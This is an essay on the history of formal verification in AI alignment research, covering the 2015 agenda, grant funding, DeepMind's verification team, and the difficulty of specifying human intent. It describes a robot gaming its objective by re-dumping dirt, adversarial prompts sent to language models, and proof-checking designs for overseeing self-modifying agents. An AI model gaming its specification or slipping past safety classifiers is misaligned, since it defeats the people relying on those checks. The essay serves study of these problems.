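# Why AI alignment researchers turned away from formal verification after 2017

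## What formal verification is, and what was hoped from it in 2015

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case covered by the stated assumptions. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers sometimes use it for software whose failure would have serious consequences. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. In 2015, verification seemed likely to become an important part of that research. A research agenda that drew thousands of signatures listed it as one of four parts of making AI robust. Within a few years, most alignment researchers were instead running experiments on trained models, and proof was a small part of their work. Whether they lost much by this depends on how much a proof can establish about a computer system.

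### Proofs and tests

A tester can check a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers by running it on some pairs and looking at the answers. If each number takes up 32 bits, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. The tester can therefore try only a sample, and will miss any mistake that appears only on untested pairs.

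Someone who wants a proof reads the program instead of running it. Suppose it has two branches. If a ≥ b, it returns a. Otherwise b is greater than a, and it returns b. In either case the result is at least as large as both numbers, so the proof covers every pair.

The argument needs a statement, written in a formal language, of what "the larger" means. This is called the specification. Here it has three clauses: the result r must satisfy r ≥ a, r ≥ b, and either r = a or r = b. The last clause is easy to forget, but without it, a program that always returned the biggest number the machine can hold would meet the specification, and someone could write a flawless proof that it did. The argument also depends on the processor comparing numbers correctly. An assumption like this, about the world in which the system runs, is called an environment assumption.

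*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure. An engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. A verifier, a program that searches for a proof of the property or for an input that violates it, then returns "yes" or "no". A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. Some tools attach a certificate to a "yes" so that others can check the result. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes the claim as E, M ⊨ P, which means that in environment E, the system M satisfies the property P.

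Automatic search often fails on large programs. People then write the proof themselves in a proof assistant, software that checks each step. The best-known example in 2015 was the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything that runs on top of it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what an abstract specification describes. They first showed that a detailed design matches the abstract specification, then that the C code matches the design. Along the way they proved more than 150 invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve. The proof implies that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

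Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools the team had to build. During verification, the team found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another processor had revealed before verification began in earnest.

The later record shows the limits of the proof. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code around it, such as the code that starts the machine. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the proofs depend on, including that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, that several hundred lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's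 memory. The developers also still test verified code to check whether the specification describes what they meant. Klein and colleagues had conceded at the start that their proof could not show this.

### The 2015 agenda

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out the agenda that brought this tradition into the discussion of AI safety. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT. Their article was the basis for an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit that Tegmark leads. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when the article came out in *AI Magazine*. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton,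 Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and people who would later shape alignment research, such as Paul Christiano. Elon Musk had also given the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

The authors divided the computer science of robust AI into four problems:

- Verification: how to prove that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
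- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also behave in ways nobody wanted ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: how to keep unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control: how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running, including the power to correct it.

The distinction between verification and validity matters most for what came later. Russell and colleagues wrote that a verification theorem about an AI agent has this form: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the theorem is correct, the agent can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong thing to require.

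Their example of a wrong ψ is a requirement that a robot vacuum cleaner clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can empty its dirt container, so it meets the requirement by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designers should have specified how clean the floor must be rather than how much dirt the robot picks up.

The same robot can also fail because φ is false. Suppose the designers correct the requirement to "the floor is clean every evening" and prove that the robot meets it if its sensor detects all dirt. In a house with a dark carpet, the sensor misses half the dirt, so the floor stays dirty. The theorem is still true, because "if φ then ψ" guarantees ψ only when φ is true.

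Russell and colleagues pointed out that the two faults can also combine, because a requirement may be harmless only while φ holds. "Pick up as much dirt as possible" is a good instruction for a robot whose container never opens indoors. If the designers assumed this and the latch is faulty, the requirement will reward the wrong behaviour.

Proof alone was therefore not enough for the agenda, and the authors never suggested that it was. Security needs its own work because attackers look for the places where φ is false, and people need control for when they discover that ψ was wrong. The authors also defined verification fairly broadly, as any method that gives high confidence that a system will satisfy formal constraints. That definition includes methods weaker than proof, although the successes they cited came from proof.

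### Grounds for hope

Their optimism about verification rested on work with the ordinary software an AI system runs on, the system's design, and the parts of it that learn. This work gave strong evidence that ordinary software could be verified, but little evidence that anything that learns could be.

For ordinary software they cited seL4 and High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a test on a small quadcopter. Professional hackers first had six weeks with the quadcopter and its source code, and by the end they could seize control of it in flight. Researchers then rewrote most of its software, about 80,000 lines, and proved that the new software is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks. The researchers also proved that it discards every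 message that is malformed or lacks proper credentials, and that every legitimate message that reaches the aircraft eventually reaches the motor controller. The hackers got another six weeks and the full source code, and failed to break in.

DARPA later tried the method on a helicopter. As the agency recounts in *HACMS*, it gave the hackers access to the part of the onboard computer that ran the camera, and they could not break out of it, even during a flight with two test pilots aboard. These results are impressive, but the researchers assumed correct hardware and excluded attackers with physical access. They proved that the quadcopter handles commands properly, but not that it flies somewhere sensible.

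The bolder hope was to verify the designs of AI systems. Russell and colleagues thought engineers should be able to do this, particularly when an agent is made of separate components whose guarantees can be combined. Russell's textbook describes agents this way, with separate modules for predicting, estimating the current state of the world, valuing outcomes, choosing actions and learning.

A self-driving car shows how proofs about separate modules could be combined. Suppose engineers prove that the car's perception module locates every obstacle to within half a metre, provided the sensors work. Separately, they prove that its planning module never steers into an obstacle, provided the reported locations are accurate to within half a metre. The first proof guarantees what the second assumes, so together they prove that the car never steers into an obstacle, provided the sensors work. The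 HACMS researchers used a tool for this kind of reasoning on the quadcopter. The method works only if the system is divided into modules and someone can state formally what passes between them. According to the 2015 paper, the field lacked a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing designs of richer kinds of agents.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" described little work on verifying learned components. It cited a few early attempts to verify neural networks, along with "partial programs", in which a designer fixes some of the structure of an agent's behaviour and leaves the rest to learning. According to the paper, much remained to be done before anyone could be confident that a learning agent would learn to satisfy its design criteria in realistic settings.

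### The long-term requests

For AI that might one day surpass people at most cognitive tasks, Russell and colleagues asked for more of the existing kinds of verification work and for some things that did not yet exist. They wanted verifiable low-level software and hardware, and a theory of how to extend guarantees from components to very large systems. They also wanted a general theory linking formal specifications to physical states of affairs, because engineers find it hard to apply proof to physical systems, especially those not designed for it. Such a theory might let engineers show rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds of action.

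Their most distinctive request concerned systems that modify or improve themselves, perhaps many times. A proof about one version is of little use once the system has become a different program, so each version would have to establish that the next one is safe.

Russell and colleagues named an obstacle that comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe the consequence for an agent reasoning about its successor. The agent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that its successor's reasoning, which works the same way, is therefore sound too, but a formal system that allows this argument is inconsistent. Russell and colleagues left open whether anyone could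 overcome the problem.

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studied such questions and left ordinary program verification to the community already working on it. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) found a partial way around Gödel's obstacle inside a proof assistant by assuming that a "large cardinal" exists, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. Much later, *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) took a more practical approach. It presents a programming-language interpreter that can rewrite its own rules, but only if each change comes with a machine-checked proof that it extends the old behaviour without disturbing it. The interpreter accepts a change that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, and rejects one that would double every numerical result.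 People still have to trust the small program that checks the proofs, so the method avoids Gödel's obstacle without removing it. The method is also far from being applicable to an AI system that retrains itself.

### Two difficulties stated at the outset

The hopes of 2015 already came with their main qualifications. One is that nobody can verify a specification. Russell and colleagues observed that words like "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition of their own, so a proof has nothing to compare the specification ψ with. They added that software engineers commonly find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code. Engineers can sometimes prove that a detailed specification satisfies a simpler one, as the seL4 developers have done for security, but then no proof has checked the simpler one.

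The other qualification is that learning makes verification harder. Designers turn to learning largely because they don't know in advance what the system will meet, and that same ignorance makes φ hard to write down. What theory offered in place of proof was a kind of statistical bound known as "probably approximately correct". In its simplest textbook form, a learner that can end up with any of |H| different rules, and finds one that fits all its training examples, needs about

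(1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the rule errs on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. For a network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers, ln |H| is about 22 million, so an error rate of 1% calls for some 2.2 billion examples. All of them must be independent draws from the same source as the cases the system will face in use. Russell and colleagues called such settings somewhat unrealistic and the required samples prohibitively large. And a bound on the error rate, however tight, is still weaker than a proof about every case.

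*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, the Future of Life Institute's longer companion document, raised the possibility that good software-engineering standards would give more confidence in large AI systems than formal verification would. It also suggested that verification might be the best method in the long run but require more resources than the teams that ended up closest to building superintelligence could spare.

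The 23 January 2015 draft of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* already contains the passages on specification and learning, so alignment researchers did not discover these difficulties after 2017.

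## How far verification actually declined

The figures on grants, papers and staff mostly suggest that verification was already a small part of alignment research in 2015 and stayed small while the field grew many times over, rather than falling from a high level. AI companies had one notable verification team, at DeepMind, which was active from about 2017 until at least 2021. Formal-methods researchers at universities, whose work mostly falls outside alignment research, did more verification than before. The evidence is patchy for all three groups, and nobody seems to have counted verification work across them consistently.

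### What the 2015 grants paid for

The best baseline is the grant programme that followed the 2015 agenda, because the same institute backed both. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, added $1,186,000. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million.

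Verification was one of the agenda's four parts, so an even split would have given it a quarter of the money. Going by the project summaries, three of the 37 teams proposed to prove things about a system:

- Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*, he planned to write programs that update beliefs in the light of evidence, and to prove that they obey the laws of probability. His argument was that AI software often keeps working tolerably well when its code contains mistakes, so testers can easily miss them.
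- André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to make it cheaper to verify machines in which a computer controls physical motion, such as cars and aircraft. His group had already used its verification tool on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with considerable effort.
- Ramana Kumar, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, received $36,750. In *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), he proposed to build a toy self-improving agent that reasons about its own modifications.

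The three grants add up to $337,563, or about 5% of the total. Verification's share rises to about 7% if we exclude $1.5 million for a policy research centre and about $450,000 for conferences and education. Spread over three years, the money would have paid for perhaps one or two junior researchers.

A fourth project is borderline. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 for methods of reasoning under uncertainty that come with certificates of accuracy, which he compared to those of formal verification. Counting his project brings the share to about 8% of the programme.

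None of the four set out to prove anything about a trained neural network. Aiken's proofs concerned ordinary software, Platzer's control systems, and Kumar's the design of an agent. Another grantee, Fuxin Li, studied why tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network, but he planned to analyse how these networks train and to estimate when their answers can be trusted.

Verification may have received so little because few people applied to do it or because the reviewers preferred other proposals. Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected applications, so there is no way to tell which. But the successful applicants' choices offer some evidence. Russell himself received a grant to study how machines can learn what people want. Paul Christiano received one to study systems that act as a human operator would have acted if asked. Three projects in the round were about learning human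 preferences from behaviour, as many as were clearly about verification.

One grantee, Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, argued against proof altogether. He wrote that proofs about self-improving systems rest on idealised assumptions about the world, run into logical obstacles that follow from Gödel's work, and require either great foresight or an impossibly long search for changes that can be proved beneficial. He wanted to let a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supported. He also called proof the "prevailing tendency" in research on such systems, so in this small area proof did start from a leading position.

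### Researchers concerned with advanced AI

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. The figures for companies are rough guesses, and the 2017 forecast is even less certain. The totals cover only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines, along with the grants described above.

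Verification makes up very little of these totals. Only Aiken's project is labelled "Verification" in the underlying budget lines. Platzer's and Kumar's projects appear under other headings, but adding them makes little difference. AI Impacts assumed that grantees spent 37% of their money in 2016 and 31% in 2017. On that assumption, the three projects together spent about $125,000 in 2016 (1.9% of the field's total) and about $105,000 in 2017 (1% of the forecast total). Verification's share roughly halved within a year, although none of the three researchers had given up, because their grants were fixed and new money went to other work.

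MIRI's work should not be counted in the starting figure for verification. MIRI left program verification to others, and its main programme was highly reliable agent design, which sought a mathematical account of reasoning and decision-making. Including it makes the starting figure much larger, because in 2014 the field consisted almost entirely of MIRI and one other organisation of similar size. MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. By 2024, as Delaney, Guest and Williams note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), it had moved away from agent design because it doubted that significant results would come in time. If this work counted as verification, verification would have made up about half the field in 2014 and fallen steeply afterwards. Confusion between the two kinds of mathematics probably explains part of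 the impression that verification collapsed.

Kumar's grant was the point at which they came closest together. In January 2017 he and MIRI's Benja Fallenstein reported on it at a conference in Asilomar, California. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe an agent in Botworld, a simulated world where robots can inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The agent has two parts:

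- The "suggester" is sophisticated and nobody has to trust it. It proposes an action, together with a proof that the action is no worse than a safe default.
- The "verifier" is small and simple enough to trust. It checks the proof and carries out the default if the proof fails.

The goal was an agent of this kind that could replace itself with a successor it had proved safe. By the time of the conference, Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal description of Botworld, a toy world, and part of a proof that the two-part design works. They judged that the complete agent was possible but would take about four more person-years. The $36,750 could not pay for that much work, and more than 25 person-years had already gone into the tools they were using.

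They were also cautious about applying formal methods to AI more generally. One slide reads "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear", although they still thought a highly reliable system should come with a formal argument. Both had chosen to work on verification for AI safety, so their doubts are better evidence about the state of the subject than an outsider's would be.

Figures for recent years show a much larger field in which verification still has a small place. Arb Research publishes an annual review of technical AI safety that sorts papers and posts into research agendas and estimates how many people work on each. The 2025 data, which Arb published as the Shallow Review, include three agendas that rely heavily on proof:

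| Agenda | Papers | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI (pairing AI with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier) | 5 | 10–100 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (proving that a safety method works if it has enough resources) | 4 | 5–10 |
| Tiling agents (how an agent can modify itself and remain safe) | 4 | 1–10 |
| *For comparison:* reverse engineering of trained networks | 33 | 100–200 |
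| *For comparison:* sparse coding (splitting a network's internal activity into interpretable features) | 44 | 50–100 |

The three proof-based agendas have 13 papers in total, compared with 77 for the two kinds of work on the insides of trained networks. The largest group of researchers does neither and instead adjusts models' behaviour by further training. Arb estimates that this group includes more than 500 people at AI companies.

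These numbers are only good for broad comparisons. Arb's reviewers say that they are not specialists in most of the areas and that they spent about two hours on each entry. The range for guaranteed safe AI, 10 to 100 people, is also so wide that it suggests nobody knows the real number. Even so, the number of people has probably risen since 2015, because the low end of that range is several times the one or two researchers that the 2015 verification grants could have supported.

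The funding data are less clear. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates AI safety funding at $111.2 million in 2024, about 17 times the 2016 figure. The comparison understates the growth, because the 2016 total includes companies' spending on their own staff, while the 2024 total covers only grants. Verification would have needed about $2 million in 2024 to keep its 2016 share of 1.9%.

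Verification may well have received more than that. The 2024 estimate includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, more than the whole field spent in 2016. But only some of this money pays for proofs. Georgia Tech, for example, describes a grant for work that combines formal methods with control theory and research on groups of autonomous machines. In Britain, a government research agency has committed £59 million to guaranteed safe AI, according to Delaney and colleagues, as part of a revival that began in 2023 and 2024. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of either sum goes to verification in the strict sense.

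Among researchers concerned with advanced AI, verification started small and for years grew more slowly than the field. Since 2024 its funding may have caught up, mostly because of governments, but the number of papers has not.

### Safety teams at AI companies

Companies had almost no verification work to abandon in 2015 because they had almost no safety researchers. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and that OpenAI and Google Brain each had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5.

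DeepMind then built a team that worked on verification openly. Pushmeet Kohli joined from Microsoft Research in about 2017 and made the robustness of machine learning his first project there. By March 2019 he led a group of seven called Robust and Verified Deep Learning. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, set out its programme. They define a bug as any behaviour that is inconsistent with a system's specification, and describe three ways to deal with bugs in trained networks:

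- searching for inputs that make the network fail
- training networks so that they meet a specification
- proving that a network meets it for every input in a given range

Formal verification was thus one of the programme's three parts, though the second part used related mathematics. The specifications were modest, and most of the work aimed to show that a network's answer about an image stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Kohli and colleagues wanted to move on to richer requirements, such as consistency with the laws of physics, but acknowledged that existing verification methods did not easily scale to modern networks.

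Kohli explained why he thought the work mattered in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). An interviewer can learn a lot about a person from a few questions, he said, because the interviewer is also human and knows roughly how people think. This does not work with a neural network, which may label a picture of a school bus correctly and then call it an ostrich after a change too slight to matter. His team therefore wanted to examine a network's answers to a whole space of questions at once.

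Kohli also compared machine learning to ordinary software. Windows used to crash constantly, he said, but after decades of work on testing and formal verification, people now expect operating systems to fail very rarely. He thought machine learning faced the same underlying problem, with a different kind of complexity. He also rejected the idea that safety work holds back progress, arguing that a driver will probably complete a one-kilometre trip without a seat belt but is much more likely to complete a trip around the world with one.

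Whether this was alignment research depends on how broadly the term is defined. DeepMind had a separate team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any task. Kohli called that team and his own "sister teams" that shared techniques. His team worked on problems in present systems, while the AGI team worked on problems expected in a few years. He thought the basic problems were similar, but that specification posed a problem specific to AGI. Engineers can specify a system with a narrow job in a limited language, but it is unclear what language would be adequate for specifying a system that can do anything.

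DeepMind's "Robust and Verified AI team" was still active and producing results in 2021. The abstract of a talk that year, in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Neural Network Verification*, credits several of the team's members, along with collaborators from Google and Carnegie Mellon. The speaker promised algorithms that can verify networks "previously considered out of reach".

There is little public evidence about the team after that. Kohli was already running DeepMind's science programme alongside the verification team in 2019. Arb's 2025 review names some thirty people who work on safety at Google DeepMind, and none of the seven from 2019 is among them. The review describes its list only as "some names", so a person missing from it may still be at the company, or may do safety work that the reviewers overlooked. There seems to be no public account of when or why the team stopped working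 under its old name. At most, the evidence shows that DeepMind had a visible verification team for about four years and that verification is no longer a visible part of its safety work.

A later count of papers is consistent with this. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to a single topic. They put 31 under better use of human feedback and 19 under mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. They put only two under "safety by design", the category that includes formal proof. Even this overstates the amount of work on proof, because the category also covers agent foundations and the emulation of human brains.

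The count could also miss some verification. A paper proving that an image classifier resists small changes to its input may well have been counted among the ten on robustness. If all ten of those papers and both papers on safety by design were verification, which is very unlikely, verification would account for 15% of the total. The count also excludes unpublished work. No comparable count exists for 2017 to 2021, when DeepMind's team was publishing, so nobody can say exactly how far the share fell. For companies, the record shows a rise from nothing, followed by a probable fall after 2021.

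### Formal-methods researchers

Work on verifying AI grew among verification specialists. The 2015 agenda could cite only a few early attempts to verify neural networks. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues credited eight papers by other groups, all from 2017 and 2018, with methods for proving or bounding what a network can output. Their own programme was largely a contribution to this academic work.

Universities have continued to work on verification. Imperial College London's *Formal Methods in AI* describes a research group there whose work includes verifying systems that learn by trial and error. Platzer's group also continued, and *Research Projects of André Platzer* lists the 2015 grant among several projects on verifying machines that interact with the physical world.

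Platzer's case also shows how a field can seem to lose researchers who have not changed what they do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* lists what his group achieved in the first year of its grant. The group released a new version of its verification tool, sped up proof search, and developed a way to record proofs so that others can check them. It put off modeling AI-based controllers until the second year. The first-year work continued what the group was already doing. In its survey, AI Impacts counted Platzer's project as AI safety while the grant lasted. It deliberately left out people who worked on verification for other reasons, so the same research would no longer have counted after the grant ended.

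Proofs about ordinary software have also spread in industry. According to All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026), Cook's team at Amazon has spent a decade proving important parts of the company's cloud systems correct, including access control, cryptography, and the layer that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. The team is now applying the same techniques to the output of AI systems, such as generated code. AI companies depend on cloud software of this kind, so some of the verified low-level software that the 2015 agenda asked for exists, although people outside alignment research produced it.

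There seems to be no yearly count of academic verification papers to compare with the figures for alignment research. Still, work on verification clearly grew, at least for trained networks, where it started from close to zero.

### Whether 2017 is the right date

There are some reasons to choose 2017 as the turning point. The projects from the 2015 grant round were due to start closing that year, and Kumar and Fallenstein gave their sceptical assessment in January. Delaney and colleagues also trace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a paper that Christiano and others published that year. RLHF, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, later became a central technique in the largest category of company safety papers.

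But several relevant changes came earlier. *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2016 as the year "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared and OpenAI's safety work picked up pace. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described safety problems researchers could study in machine-learning systems. Steunebrink had argued in 2015 for testing over proof. The agenda had described the main difficulties before any of the grants went out.

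For trained networks, 2017 was closer to a turning point toward verification than away from it. The earliest academic papers that Kohli and colleagues credited date from that year, and Kohli joined DeepMind at about the same time. Any decline in verification at AI companies is more likely to have come after 2021.

The year 2017 is better understood as the start of an alternative's rise than as the start of verification's decline. Around then, researchers gained a practical way to do alignment work on trained models, and the field began to grow quickly. Alignment researchers had never put much money or many people into verification, so the main question is why so few of those who joined the field afterwards took it up.

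## The missing specification of human intent

One possible reason is that a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody could write down the statement that alignment researchers cared about most. The argument has four steps:

1. A proof needs a specification.
2. Nobody can write a specification of what people want from a general assistant.
3. A proof about a substitute guarantees only the substitute.
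4. Verification therefore cannot deliver alignment.

Steps 1 and 3 follow from what a proof is. The dispute is about step 2 and how much step 4 rules out.

### Specifications of small programs

Even very small programs are hard to specify. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Some people would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, while others would expect 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. Both readings are easy to write formally, but only the person who made the request knows which one is right.

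Experts also overlook gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

A verifier cannot detect that a program's formal specification fails to match its description in English. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested 182 cases with such a mismatch, and the program passed verification in all of them. The cases come from a benchmark designed to contain mismatches that pass verification, so they don't show how common mismatches are.

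Amster and colleagues also built a tool that finds many of them. One language model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original description, and a second model compares the translation with that description. Averaged over matching and mismatching cases, the tool was right about 93% of the time on these programs, compared with 84% for a single model that saw the description and the specification together.

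This progress depends on the request being clear. People agree on what two lists have in common, so a reviewer who notices the empty-list trick knows which clause to add, but they don't agree on everything a general assistant should and should not do. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, notes that a designer can describe precisely which tiles of an image puzzle contain a traffic light, but that for many other tasks the designer's intentions are difficult to capture in mathematical language. Seshia and colleagues thought that writing a specification was "perhaps even impossible" for a learned component whose task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person.

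Nobody has yet written a specification of what people want from an assistant, though it may be possible to write one.

### Three drafts of one requirement

To prove that an assistant never gives dangerous instructions, a developer first needs a rule for deciding which answers are dangerous. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) lists three possibilities: a blacklist of words, a trained classifier and human moderators. Each can serve as a draft of the specification.

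A list of forbidden strings is a completely formal specification and is easy to enforce. The developer can place a small program between the model and the user that withholds any answer containing a listed string, and then prove that the program works. Because the program is ordinary software, the proof requires no knowledge of the network. But it shows only that users never see those strings. The model can still give dangerous instructions by using a synonym or another language, and the program may withhold a harmless chemistry lesson because it contains listed strings.

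Nazeri and colleagues' experiments show how crude such a list is. They asked language models for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three acids. They used the same list whether the prompt mentioned a bomb or claimed authorisation and peaceful purposes. One answer they counted as harmful would be useless to a bomb-maker, because its first ingredient is the explosive itself under another name. The mathematics is still sound. In one setting, they proved that the model names a listed acid with a probability of at least 6 in 10 million, although ordinary sampling with the same budget had found no such answer.

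**Agreement with a trained classifier.** The developer could instead require that a classifier trained on examples of safe and dangerous answers never flag what the assistant writes. A classifier is a mathematical function, so this requirement is also a formal specification, and unlike a list, it can take context into account.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on the probability that a language model's answer will pass a classifier. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and hence to every complete answer. The program explores the most probable answers first and runs the classifier on each. If answers with a total probability of 0.70 pass and answers with a total of 0.10 fail, the true chance of passing must lie between 0.70 and 0.90, whatever the unexplored answers contain. In a test with 300 adversarial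 prompts, the program certified one small model as safe from toxic language on 142 of them. The model counted as safe on a prompt if it had at least a 90% chance of giving an answer the classifier accepts, for answers of up to 32 tokens.

Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that their guarantees are relative to whichever test the user chooses. *BEAVER* therefore cannot show that the classifier is right. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) has the same limit. It describes a method that erases parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. The method is guaranteed to catch a harmful request to which an attacker has added distracting text, up to a set length, but only if the filter recognises the original request as harmful.

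Requiring an assistant to satisfy a classifier can also make the classifier's mistakes matter more. Suppose an assistant would give 1,000 dangerous answers, and the classifier recognises 990 of them. Training the assistant until it provably never triggers the classifier removes those 990. The other ten remain, and the training may have made them more likely because it never penalised them.

**What a careful human would judge.** The third draft comes closest to what the developer meant, but it is not a formal specification, because no formula describes the human's judgment. Nazeri and colleagues' method can work with human moderators, since it needs verdicts only on the answers it explores. Those verdicts are enough to prove that the probability of a harmful answer is at least a certain value. To prove that harmful answers never occur, the developer would need a verdict on every possible answer,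 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens.

The developer could replace the human with a mathematical model of the human's judgments. But someone has to build this model from examples, which brings the developer back to the second draft. Even a system proven to satisfy the third draft could be dangerous, because a careful person may not recognise a hazard in an unfamiliar field, and the same instructions can be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another.

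The example supports step 3. As the drafts get closer to what the developer meant, they become harder to use in a proof.

### Christiano's three ways round the problem

In a February 2018 essay, Paul Christiano worried that a powerful system could do irreversible damage by failing just once, so good average performance would not be enough. He considered three ways to prevent such failures: training against an adversary that searches for them, verification, and looking inside the model. He thought verification faced two problems, complexity, which was difficult but not clearly hopeless, and specification, which looked at first glance like "an unfixable deal-breaker".

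He then described three possible ways round it.

The first was to use a slow model of the overseer as the specification. The overseer is whoever or whatever judges the system's behaviour. Because the overseer is a physical process, developers would have to learn a model of it and then trust that model. Christiano acknowledged that this only moves the problem. But the overseer model never has to run while the system is in use, so it can be far slower than the system. Verification could then transfer the reliability of the slow, trusted model to a fast one.

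The second was to build trust in steps. Christiano hoped to create strong overseers by "amplification", which combines many uses of a weaker system into a more capable one. If developers had a trusted model of the weak system, they would also have one of the stronger overseer made from it. They could use that overseer as the specification for the next system, and so on. The first step would still need a trusted model that did not come from an earlier one. Christiano suggested starting with a narrow range of questions, with weak models, or with a simple core of explicit reasoning that involves no human.

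The third was to search for failures without a written specification. An adversary looks for an input that makes the system behave badly. Proving that no such input exists by checking every one is impractical for a system with even 100 on-off switches, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings. Provers often avoid this by giving the adversary more freedom. If the adversary may also set switches partway between on and off, a short calculation can sometimes bound the worst possible result. If the bound shows that none of these settings causes a failure, then none of the real settings does, since they are included among them.

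Christiano proposed doing the same with a checker that recognises catastrophes. The checker would also have to judge the adversary's extra options, and it is unclear how, because a person can say whether a real answer is catastrophic but not whether something halfway between two answers is. Christiano noted that the result would have "a subtle statistical interpretation" and would not be a traditional certificate. This proposal is the most direct challenge to step 1, but it still depends on trusting the checker.

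He found none of the three satisfactory on its own, but together they made him optimistic that verification could be useful, probably as a partial solution alongside other methods.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher and writer of the *Alignment Newsletter*, was less hopeful. He agreed that the lack of a specification ruled out verification unless it was combined with something else. He thought guarantees could in theory be carried from one model to another, but that this would be very demanding in practice, because most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification. A model of an overseer is slow to query, and someone would also have to extend its judgments to every possible input. He also thought large improvements were likely, since few people had studied this setting.

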